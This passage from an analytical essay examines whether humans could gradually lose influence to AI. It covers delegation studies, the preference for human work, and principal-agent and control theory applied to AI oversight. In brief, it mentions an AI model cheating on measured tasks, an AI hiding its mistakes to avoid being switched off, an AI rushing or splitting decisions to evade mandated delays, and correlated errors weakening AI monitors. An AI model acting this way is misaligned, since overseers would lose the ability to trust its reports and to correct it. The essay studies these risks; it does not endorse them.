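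The dates are not very reliable. The two rates come from studies of things like outsourcing and individual skill loss, and no one has measured them in a government run by AI. The equation also has no term for hiring or training, so human ability can stay level or fall but never rise. For a government that adopts the usual safeguards, such as a register of challenges to AI decisions, the paper's main text gives 25 to 35 years, but one of its charts gives about 25, plus or minus four. The mechanism is still plausible, because the software company whose reviewers could not keep up let more changes through without human review, even without a crisis.

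### What do people already hand over to AI?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide the best large-scale evidence on individuals. They used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for three ways a conversation could disempower someone. It could leave her with false beliefs about reality, replace her value judgements with the assistant's, or lead her to act against her own values.

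They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might persuade her that the forest is only scrubland, or nudge her into ranking economic needs above nature when she doesn't really think so. Or she might know the facts and what she thinks but, short of time, submit a comment written by the assistant that doesn't reflect her view.

Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships, lifestyle and health. In one pattern, people asked what to text a romantic interest and got exact wording, emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. Some of these conversations ran to more than 100 exchanges, and users appeared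 to send the messages with little or no change.

Even a low rate can affect many conversations. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025. If each had one conversation a week, a rate of one in a thousand would mean 800,000 conversations a week. This figure is only an illustration, because the true rate was lower for Claude and could be quite different for another product.

Users also seemed to like these conversations, giving a thumbs-up more often to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to the average conversation. Companies train assistants partly on what users prefer, so training could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, and found that it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful,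 honest and harmless ones. People may also have good reasons to want someone else to decide, as when they ask a friend to choose from a menu.

Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. The cause may be a change in the models, in who sends feedback, or in how much those people trust AI.

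The study mostly measures potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did next or what she really values. A user who asks for a script may throw it away. Some transcripts did show actual harm, including people who sent AI-drafted messages and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But the study doesn't measure how often potential harm becomes actual harm. It could also miss harm that builds up over months, since it examines conversations one at a time. Two of its four authors, including the lead author, were at Anthropic, Claude's developer, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

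Even perfect data on individual harm would not show whether society is losing influence, because someone with badly mistaken beliefs can still cast the deciding vote, while someone who sees everything clearly may have no vote. The rates also do not show whether the conversations push people in the same direction. If a million users each picked up a different odd idea, the effects on an election might largely cancel out, but a much smaller shift in one direction could decide it.

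Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If those teams produce more but reflect their members' values less faithfully, a growing share of economic and cultural work could drift from what anyone wants while people still appear to be doing it. The study does not test this idea, which would help explain how people could lose influence long before they lost their jobs.

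### Would owners and voters give up power?

Some criticism comes from people who also worry about AI. According to a commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger think gradual disempowerment is a problem but not an existential threat by itself. An existential threat is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

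Sceptics argue that self-interest would keep some people in control unless their AI systems were secretly disloyal, which is a different danger from falling behind. Shareholders do not want to lose their companies, and politicians do not want to lose office. If they have honest, loyal AI advisers, they can ask whether a proposed change would leave them powerless, and reject it if so. They don't need to be unselfish or to coordinate with anyone.

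Defenders of the argument reply that leaders have less freedom than this assumes. A chief executive who slows down to consult may lose to a rival who doesn't, and the board may replace her with someone bolder. In their example, two groups each tell their own AI to make the group as powerful as possible, but the second adds that its people must stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, it will probably be the first, and its people may no longer control it.

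The sceptics answer that a loyal AI could compete just as hard and still hand over the proceeds at the end. Keeping people in charge would then be only a small disadvantage. The disagreement is partly about whether it sets a competitor back once or repeatedly. Suppose two companies start out equal, and one gives up 5 per cent of its size, once, to keep people in charge. Fifty years later it is still 95 per cent as large as its rival. If it falls behind by 5 per cent every year instead, it ends up only 8 per cent as large. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because nobody has run a large company with AI systems that could manage it without people.

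I find the sceptics more convincing about owners than about everyone else.

Their argument holds for people who already control something that AI makes more valuable. A warehouse worker with no shares has little to bargain with, however honest her AI adviser is. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* likewise concludes that the convincing versions of the scenario either rely on disloyal AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. In the second case, humans would still decide the direction of civilisation, as with the ten directors who steer the world through their machines, but nearly everyone would be a beneficiary at best.

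The possible responses depend on whether anyone is likely to end up in control. If a few people are, others can identify them and try to restrain them, but this won't work if nobody is in control, because there is no one to restrain or persuade.

### Did these systems ever serve people?

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that economies and states never served people's interests. Companies sold cigarettes long after they knew the dangers, and most people in history had no vote. The argument can still hold, because it requires only that things could get worse. A state that already serves its citizens badly might serve them even worse once it no longer needs them.

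Historically, being needed has not reliably protected people. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers, who had almost no influence over how their owners treated them. Most societies look after young children, though they do no work that the economy needs. Workers seem to be protected when they can withhold something that others need, or rely on someone who can. Nurses can resign and soldiers can refuse to fire, but enslaved people faced violence if they stopped work.

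This narrows the argument but does not defeat it. AI would take the power to withhold work away from those who now have it, and might leave nobody with that power to speak for those who already lack it. Laws and habits of care could still protect people, as they protect children, for as long as those who control the machines chose to keep those laws and habits.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario leaves out conflict. In his reading, it includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and none that slows a process down, as when job losses lead to protests and protests lead to new laws. People in the scenario, as he reads it, become onlookers while society slides towards disaster.

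He points out that new technology has often met organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers include many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government has tighter control over companies, he thinks several different paths are more likely than a single worldwide slide.

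Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI change society enough to redirect the technology, possibly before it arrives. A prediction that people will be disempowered could then make itself false. If enough voters believed it, they might elect a government that prevented the disempowerment.

This is a good objection to any claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but a weaker one to the claim that it is possible. Jedlička accepts that people could still lose control permanently. Resistance can also fail. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička also notes that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades.

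The timing of resistance may matter most. Hollywood writers won limits on studios' use of AI by striking for nearly five months in 2023, when the studios could not make their programmes without them. The same strike would achieve little against a studio that could use AI to write its scripts, and a street protest would be easier to ignore if machines also staffed the police. People therefore have the most power to resist before they lose their influence, when many of them will have rising wages and little reason to believe they will lose it.

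## Does anything about human beings keep them central whatever machines can do?

The Hollywood writers won their strike because the studios still needed them. If people could do or be something that no machine ever could, others might always need them, however quickly AI improved. Human exceptionalism is the view that humans differ from all other beings in a way that gives them a special role or status. Some defenders point to human abilities, such as reasoning, creativity, judgment and understanding. Others point to human nature, because people are conscious, live in bodies, die and, on some views, have a dignity that comes from God. A third argument is based on relationships, because people want other people to care for them, judge them, entertain them and compete with them.

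Any of these claims could be true without helping people keep their influence. Dairy cows, for example, are almost certainly conscious. That gives them moral status, meaning that others ought to take their interests into account, but it doesn't give them a say in how the farm is run.

### Has science already answered the question?

In 1917 Sigmund Freud wrote that science had dealt three blows to human self-love. Copernicus had moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin had shown that people descend from other animals, and Freud believed he had shown that people are not masters of their own minds. Fifty years later, the historian Bruce Mazlish added that people would also have to give up a "fourth discontinuity", the sharp line they draw between themselves and machines. In the 2026 essay *The AI Delusion*, Miah sees today's insistence on human uniqueness as the same reflex, and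 suggests that it may come more from psychological need than from fact.

This history proves nothing by itself. A belief can be true even if people need to believe it, and a list of refuted beliefs leaves out those that survived, such as the belief that no other species has written a constitution. The earlier discoveries also didn't reduce human influence, since they gave no other species new abilities, and human power over the planet grew enormously after Copernicus and Darwin. Machines that can do people's work could change who makes decisions, even if nobody's view of human nature changed.

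### Is there anything that only people can do?

The best case for a special human ability is that people decide which tasks are worth doing, notice when a rule has stopped making sense, and understand why the work matters. Machines have done best where someone had already defined the task and could check the result. OpenAI's researchers, for example, still choose what their agents study.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered several arguments that machines could never think, including what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, that thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. He suspected that this feeling affects most people who consider the subject. They would like to prove that humans are necessarily superior, because then humans would be in no danger of losing their "commanding position".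 Turing thought the argument too weak to need refuting and suggested consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

He was right that a frightening conclusion can still be true. But his reply doesn't apply to people who want to control or delay the machines because they accept that machines might surpass them.

Turing also listed things that people said a machine would never do, such as fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. They rarely gave reasons, and he thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which did one narrow job.

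Later predictions of this kind have often failed. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might get bored and want to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion. Many people concluded that chess requires less intelligence than they had thought. They may have been right, but people who redefine intelligence every time a machine succeeds can't use their definition to predict what machines will never do.

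The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin studied a similar shift in *The AI Effect* (2023). According to Stanford's business school, about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable qualities of trees, then rated how essential each of 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that people see as distinctively human, such as personality, morality and relationships. In another of the studies, just mentioning AI advances produced the effect. But participants gave these ratings soon after reading, so they don't show whether people will get used to AI's progress or keep finding new distinctions, a question raised in a blog post from SPSP, a society of social psychologists.

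Art critics seem to have made the same move. *Moving the Goal Posts* reports that after the release of ChatGPT, people discussing art on Reddit and critics writing for Artnet gave more weight to criteria that do not apply to AI. This can be sensible, as when photography made a good likeness easy to produce and gave painters reason to care about other things. But a change in what people value is not evidence of a limit on what machines can do.

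The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's shows that human minds can do something no machine can. According to the theorem, any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statement, and Lucas thought a person could see that the statement was true. Alan Turing had already answered a version of this argument. He replied that nobody had shown that people are free of such limits, and that a person who outwits one machine has not outwitted them all.

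In practice, machines have also become good at mathematics that takes insight. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems with proofs written in ordinary language. A few students did better, but that was more than a year ago.

Persuasion may not require fellow feeling. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues arranged online debates among 900 people and GPT-4. The model was about as persuasive as human debaters. When it also had a few personal facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 per cent of the cases where the two differed.

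These results don't show that machines will eventually do everything. Turing gave a more general reason to doubt that there is a fixed limit. With enough memory and speed, a digital computer can imitate any machine that moves between definite states. The brain isn't such a machine, because small differences in a nerve impulse can matter. Turing compared it to a differential analyser, a mechanical calculator that works with continuous quantities and might give a slightly different value for pi each time. A digital computer couldn't predict each answer, but it could choose values from 3.12 to 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner could not tell the two machines apart. Nobody has proved that a computer can imitate the brain in the same sense, but if it can, no human skill is out of its reach in principle.

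Even an ability that only humans would ever have would bring influence only if someone with power needed it. If humans alone could write great poems, that would not change how machines ran a town's budget. People would be in a much stronger position if they alone could tell a sound budget from a ruinous one, but the influence would belong to those who had the skill. Similarly, a problem that only a few hundred mathematicians could solve would protect only those mathematicians. Comparative advantage might keep many more people in work without requiring exceptional ability, but it doesn't guarantee any particular wage.

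### What would human nature protect?

Machine success does less to weaken the claim about human nature. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document on AI from January 2025, holds that a person's worth comes from being made in the image of God and does not depend on skills or achievements. Immanuel Kant reached a similar view through reason, arguing that persons have a dignity beyond any price. Neither view is weakened when a machine wins a gold medal in mathematics.

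Some religious believers say that only beings with souls can think. Turing replied that this limits God's power, since an all-powerful God could give a soul to an elephant or a machine. A believer can answer that God's ability to give a machine a soul is no evidence that He will.

Other differences don't depend on religion. A developer can restore a deleted model from a copy, but a person has only one body and one life. If a town votes against a flood barrier, its residents are the ones who could drown. That is a strong reason to let them decide, but it doesn't by itself give them the power to do so. Consciousness may be another difference. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, on the strictest version of this view, nobody can know that other people think either.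 The dispute continues, but a machine could have influence without having feelings, for example by writing the town's budget.

*The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor 2024) is the best-known recent defence of human nature against comparison with machines. In it, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to calling AI systems "superhuman". At a conference in 2023 she asked Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could be superhuman just because it solved problems faster. She thinks the word reduces humanity to the performance of tasks and so encourages people to value human agency less. She argues that the most ordinary person does vastly more than the most powerful AI system.

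This argument defends human worth, but it doesn't show that people will stay in control. Deep Blue didn't need to enjoy chess to win, and a system better than people at winning contracts, lawsuits and elections wouldn't need an inner life to end up in control. Vallor doesn't claim otherwise, and she agrees with Bengio that unreliable AI in critical infrastructure is dangerous and that governments urgently need to control it.

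Her argument could still matter for influence, because people who see themselves as slow, error-prone problem-solvers may hand over decisions more readily. Evidence on how AI changes people's view of humanity is mixed. Santoro and Monin found that readers put more weight on distinctively human traits. But PsyPost describes research on an effect called assimilation-induced dehumanisation, in which people who encounter machines with humanlike emotions group them with humans and then see humans as slightly less human. Neither kind of study measures whether people then delegate more.

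Moral status can give people influence if institutions act on it. Some American states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and Congress began to ban the tests in 1965. Adult citizens of democracies now generally have an equal vote regardless of how they would do on a test. That principle would be very useful to people whom machines outperform, as long as governments still obeyed election results. The principle depends on people choosing to uphold it, and they might do so partly out of loyalty to their own species, which the philosopher Bernard Williams defended.

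### How strongly do people prefer people?

A machine can learn to do a nurse's job, but if patients want a human nurse because she is human, better machines will not satisfy them. This makes the claim about relations between people the hardest one for technology to overturn. Whether the claim is true depends on how much people care who made or did something, which researchers have tested many times.

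*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described an emotional experience and then read a sympathetic reply. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive than the others did.

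In one of the studies the difference was 0.34 standard deviations, and 0.47 in a smaller student replication by Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*. If ratings in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a difference of $d$ standard deviations means that a random rating from the human-label group beats one from the AI-label group with probability

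$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. That comes to about 60 per cent for the original study and 63 per cent for the replication, where 50 per cent would mean that the label made no difference. The effect is real but modest. People's choices suggest something stronger, because some participants would wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot could answer at once, according to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*. They may be giving up some quality as well as time. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, reports that people rate AI's wording as more empathic than human wording, although the label "AI" lowers the rating.

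Readers react to the label similarly. Across 16 experiments with about 27,000 people, learning that AI had written or helped to write a piece lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports that nothing the researchers tried, including giving the AI a name and a gender, reliably removed this penalty. Readers were just as harsh when a person had used AI as a tool, so writers who use it may lose the premium given to human work if readers know.

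The preference may not last. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that the label had a small effect on how much people liked a picture and a moderate effect on how much meaning they saw in it. Both effects varied considerably between studies, and the bias was weaker among younger people. De Rooij compares it to early unease about photography. *Defending humankind* (2023) found a stronger bias among people who believe that only humans can be creative, so it could fade if fewer people believed that.

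People who prefer human writing may not pay more for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the first part of a story by GPT-4, telling half that a well-known author had written it and the other half that AI had. The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations. But both groups would give up almost the same amount of their bonus to read the ending. The difference was about 1 per cent and could easily be chance. This was true even of the 36 per cent who said they would pay more for human writing.

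Readers halfway through a story may just want to know how it ends. They also had no human story to choose instead, and a choice can reveal preferences that ratings miss. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) found that ratings and choices gave conflicting results, with the preference for human art appearing when people chose between works. A better test would offer a human story and an AI story side by side, with the human one priced higher.

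### Does the preference survive when people can't tell?

In late 2024 a blog posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and more than 11,000 readers tried to identify which ones a human had made. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed their answers in *Beauty Is Human*. The median reader got 60 per cent right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

Readers also named a favourite picture. They thought a human had made it 76.6 per cent of the time, but other people thought so of the same pictures only 54.6 per cent of the time. The gap was about as large for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones. Readers may have taken their own pleasure as a sign of a human artist, or enjoyed a picture more because they believed a human had made it, and the data can't separate these explanations. Even among the readers most hostile to AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI-made favourite,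 and many of them thought a human had made it.

People therefore still want human work, but a seller can satisfy that preference by falsely labeling AI work as human. Suspicion of AI use also hurts honest workers. Rubin and colleagues found that participants who suspected AI had helped with a supposedly human reply thought it less empathic. As AI improves, a therapist who writes every message herself may get less credit for it.

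*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues for systems to verify that a person did the work. It proposes asking whether a person's judgement, attention or presence is part of what the customer is buying or only incidental. Chess already has such a system. Programs can beat any grandmaster, but people still watch grandmasters play each other, and organisers search the players for hidden devices. Work done in person is also fairly easy to verify, at least until robots look human, but it is much harder to verify that a person wrote an email.

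### How much influence could this demand support?

In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, expects the demand for human involvement to support many jobs, which he calls the relational sector. He points out that farming employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now. As food got cheaper, people spent more of their money on other things, and workers moved to the industries that supplied them. If AI makes most goods cheap, he expects more spending to go to teachers, nurses, therapists and craftspeople. In one of his experiments, people valued a human-made art print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy, but an AI-made one only 21 per cent more, apparently because they assume that a machine can always make another.

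Education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. But customers may not want a person to do all of that work. Imas gives the example of a doctor whose patients may want her to deliver the diagnosis but don't care who fills in the insurance forms. If people insisted on a human for only a quarter of the hours, those jobs would shrink to about 12.5 million full-time ones, unless demand for those hours grew.

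The economist Philip Trammell doubts that it will grow enough. In a reply to Imas, he notes that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages yet spend almost nothing on human performers, because inventors kept creating new things to buy. AI should speed this up. In a joint interview with both economists, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that money flows out of the human economy and little flows back, because people buy goods from machines but machines have no demand for human baristas.

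A simple model shows what follows if people can sell only this kind of work, and only to each other. Let $W$ be their total wages, $K$ their income from everything else, mainly property, and $s$ the share of all their income that they spend on human services. Then $W = s(W + K)$, which gives

$$W = \frac{s}{1-s}\,K$$

If people spend 30 per cent of their income on each other's services, every £100 of property income supports about £43 of wages. If none of them owns any property, wages are zero, however strongly they prefer services provided by people. That preference can spread property income to people who own no property, but it can't replace that income.

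Workers in such an economy would depend on the tastes of people who own things, which is a weak basis for influence. In 1911 more than a million women worked as domestic servants in England and Wales. Their employers wanted them in the house every day, and none of them could vote for Parliament. Servants could resign, and a good cook had some bargaining power over her hours, but she had very little influence over the direction of the country.

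The preference for people would give humans far more influence if it covered judges, ministers and generals as well as cooks. A public that insists on a human judge gives that judge power over the verdict, and a machine's greater accuracy alone would not take it away. But the public would have to insist that she actually decide the case. If a machine drafts every ruling and she signs forty a day, it is false to tell the defendant that a human judged the case.

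## Can a slower party stay in charge of a faster one?

People may be able to direct AI systems without matching them in knowledge or speed, since they already direct people and institutions that know more or act faster than they do. A judge who has never designed a bridge can hear engineers for opposing sides disagree about why one collapsed, then make a binding ruling. Company boards that meet eight times a year direct chief executives who make decisions every hour, and voters who think about politics for a few minutes a week can remove a government with half a million officials.

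### Why do managers obey slower owners?

Economists study these relationships with principal-agent theory. The principal wants something done, and the agent does it, usually with better information and some interests of her own. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the cost of hiring an agent into three parts, using the example of a company's owners and its manager. The owners spend money on watching the manager, the manager spends money on showing that they can trust her, and the owners still lose something because her decisions don't exactly match their wishes.

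Owners have four main ways to limit that loss. They can pay the manager for the results they want, inspect her work, dismiss her, or take advice from people who would gain by exposing her mistakes. Inspection and dismissal work together. If the manager could gain $g$ from a decision that harms the owners, they would discover it with probability $q$, and dismissal would cost her $L$, then cheating doesn't pay as long as

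$$qL > g$$

A manager who would lose £500,000 in future pay if caught cheating, and who has a one in five chance of being caught, has no financial reason to cheat for less than £100,000. The owners don't need to understand her job as well as she does, as long as they notice the damage often enough.

They also need to recognise it in time. The directors of the East India Company were in London, and letters to or from India took about six months. In 1784 Parliament declared that conquest in India was contrary to the nation's wishes and honour. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, conquered large parts of the country anyway. The directors got him recalled in 1805, but by then he had already taken the territory, and the company kept it.

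### Would the same tools work on AI systems?

A bonus can't motivate an AI system that has no use for money. Its developer instead shapes its aims during training by rewarding some kinds of behaviour, a method that shares a weakness with performance pay. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying people for the part of a job that is easy to measure draws their effort away from the rest. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol looks like an extreme case of this. Customers can still influence the company that supplies the system, for example by refusing to pay for bad work.

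AI agents are easier to inspect than employees in one respect, because a company can record everything an agent reads and writes, which few employees would tolerate. But people can read only a tiny part of that record (50 transcripts a week at Anthropic, for example), so machines would do most of the inspecting.

Dismissal removes a human manager, and the threat of it deters her from doing the job badly. The threat works only on an agent that wants to keep its position, and an AI system that wanted to keep running would have a reason to hide its mistakes. Removing the system works whatever it wants and requires no notice or severance pay, but it does depend on having a replacement. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the board had gone.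 The board had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't run the company without the people who supported him. A town would have the same problem if switching off its AI budget system left it unable to pay its nurses the following week.

Rival advisers may be the most promising tool. Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that a decision-maker who knows very little can still learn the truth from advisers with opposing interests, if the advisers can prove what they say and at least one of them always gains by revealing a missing fact. A town could cheaply ask three AI systems to look for errors in its draft budget. If each system missed a particular error one time in ten, and their misses were independent, all three would miss it only once in a thousand times. Three copies of one model would tend to miss the same errors, so the chance of all three missing one would stay close to one in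 ten. Buying from different companies helps less than it might seem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one public test, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

All four tools could therefore remain usable in some form. But if AI systems do the work, inspect it and advise people on it, people stay in charge only as long as those systems don't all fail in the same way at once.

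### Ashby's law

A more general objection comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he set out the law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of different states something can be in or responses it can make, and the law holds that a controller's variety limits how much control it can have.

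Imagine a dial with 12 positions. A disturbance moves it to any of them, and an operator can then turn it back by zero, one or two places. She can bring positions 1, 2 and 3 to 1, positions 4, 5 and 6 to 4, and so on, which leaves four possible results. She cannot do better. With only three responses to 12 disturbances, she must use the same response for at least four of them, and the same turn from four different positions ends in four different places:

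$$\text{outcomes} \ge \frac{\text{disturbances}}{\text{responses}} = \frac{12}{3} = 4$$

She would need 12 responses to hold the dial at a single position. The worry is that people have very few responses to AI systems that can do a vast number of things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes requisite variety one of its four conditions for being in control, and includes in it how often and how quickly someone can act. An operator who picks one of three responses once a day has three options for that day, while a machine that picks one of three every hour has $3^{24}$, or about 282 billion, possible sequences.

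The law is correct, but people can often manage with few responses because they don't care about every difference between outcomes. If the dial is dangerous only at position 12, the operator needs just two responses, turning it back one place from 12 and otherwise leaving it alone. The calculation also assumes that one response never brings two disturbances to the same result, but in practice it often does. Cancelling a contract works whether the supplier is stealing, incompetent or about to go bankrupt. If a response can bring up to $k$ disturbances to the same result, the minimum number of outcomes falls to $12/(3k)$, which is one when $k$ is 4. Such responses are crude, though, because cancelling the contract also stops the work that was going well.

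People can also direct a regulator that has more variety than they do, an arrangement Ashby discussed. Someone who sets a thermostat to 19 degrees supplies one number, and the thermostat deals with every draught and open window. This is safe because she can check the temperature on a thermometer that the thermostat can't tamper with. An AI system that wrote a budget and also compiled the figures on how well the budget had worked would be much harder to direct.

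Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one, so humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. They also warn that AI can cause people to lose control without gaining any itself, by disrupting what people rely on.

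### Do people need to understand what they control?

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem in the paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The theorem appears to rule out a slower party staying in charge, because people may never have a good model of an AI system far more capable than they are.

The theorem proves much less than its title suggests. Let $S$ be the state of the system, $R$ the regulator's response, and $Z$ the outcome that the two produce together. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as good if it made the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measured by its entropy:

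$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as the probabilities spread out. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response $R$ to the same system state $S$, so that $R = h(S)$ for some rule $h$. Varying the response at random can't make the outcome more predictable. They called $h$ a model because it assigns a state of the regulator to each state of the system.

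John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that few people would call such a rule a model. The theorem's regulator sees the system's state directly, so it has nothing to infer, and the rule may even give the same response to every state. Wentworth then proved a version closer to the original theorem's title, in which the regulator has only partial evidence about the system and must decide what to remember before it learns its goal. If the possible goals are varied enough and the regulator remembers no more than it needs, its memory must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's states, given the evidence.

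Together, the two results suggest that a town's residents would need to know more to stay central than to protect a single interest. If they will only ever want low taxes, they could use a simple rule, such as dismissing the contractor whenever taxes rise by more than 2 per cent. But if they want to be able to change their minds later about growth, farmland or schools, they need to know much more about the town, or have an honest adviser who does.

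### Can people choose the goals and leave the means to machines?

Britain has run monetary policy this way since 1997. The government sets a target for inflation, now 2 per cent, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rates to reach it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write a public letter explaining why. When inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, people didn't need to know how to set interest rates to see that the Bank had missed its target.

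This works because the goal is a single number that a separate office measures. Most of what people want from a town is harder to specify. If they tell an AI system to raise house prices, it could do so by blocking new homes. The line between goals and means also differs from person to person. An accountant may see closing a village school as a way to balance the budget, but to the parents it may be the end of the village. People would need to be able to take back a choice of means once they discovered they cared about it, and someone would have to tell them the choice existed.

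### Would it help to give everyone an AI delegate?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with the systems around them. Each resident's delegate could read all four thousand pages of the draft budget, negotiate with the other delegates and perhaps vote on her behalf.

Delegates that voted could get the result wrong even if they were usually right about each person. If 55 per cent of residents want new sewers, and delegates misread one person in four on both sides, then the share voting for the sewers is

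$$0.55 \times 0.75 + 0.45 \times 0.25 = 0.525$$

The majority for the sewers survives because the errors partly cancel out. But if the delegates still misread one in four supporters and only one in ten opponents, recorded support falls to about 46 per cent and the sewers are voted down, even though the delegates are now right about 82 per cent of residents instead of 75 per cent. A bias in one developer's delegates could affect every town that used them.

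A delegate that only advised would be safer. It could tell a resident which three items in the budget she would probably object to and leave the vote to her, so she could still vote differently from what it predicted. But she would have to trust the company that made it, and richer residents might buy better ones. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* predicts that people will try delegates and similar measures anyway, but that these probably won't remove the competitive pressure to give AI more control.

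### Decisions that have to wait

After the stock market crash of October 1987, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which stop all trading when prices fall too fast. Traders whose computers act in thousandths of a second must then wait while people read the news and think. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day. Circuit breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

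Even a very short pause can help protect a market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in a few minutes, partly because automated traders were reacting to one another. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market was enough for prices there to steady and then recover. Nobody can deliberate in five seconds, though, so a pause meant to give people a say has to last as long as they take to decide.

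Delays can also make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its stock markets for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. On the fourth day, shares fell that far within half an hour of trading, and regulators abandoned the scheme that night. Many investors had apparently rushed to sell before the market shut. An AI system, or the company running it, might similarly rush a decision through before a delay applied, or split a large decision into parts too small to trigger one.

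Mandatory delays make most sense where waiting does little harm and mistakes are hard to undo. Sweden's parliament can change the constitution only by voting for the change twice, with a general election in between. A town could require a similar delay before selling its land or changing who may switch off the budget system, but it couldn't wait like that when defending its computers against an attack.

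*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* questions how much good it does to require human oversight of important decisions if the overseers don't understand what is happening and expect to lose their jobs if they argue or slow things down. A legal delay would reduce the pressure not to slow things down, because it applies to every competitor and no manager can gain by dropping it, as the manager in the ten-hour cycle could. But an overseer who cannot judge a decision today may be no better able to judge it in six months.

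Slow procedures also help make decisions acceptable. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) that arrangements for living together work only while people regard them as legitimate. If faster systems make public debate pointless, people may resist or withdraw, and even efficient arrangements could then break down.

### Should AI itself slow down?

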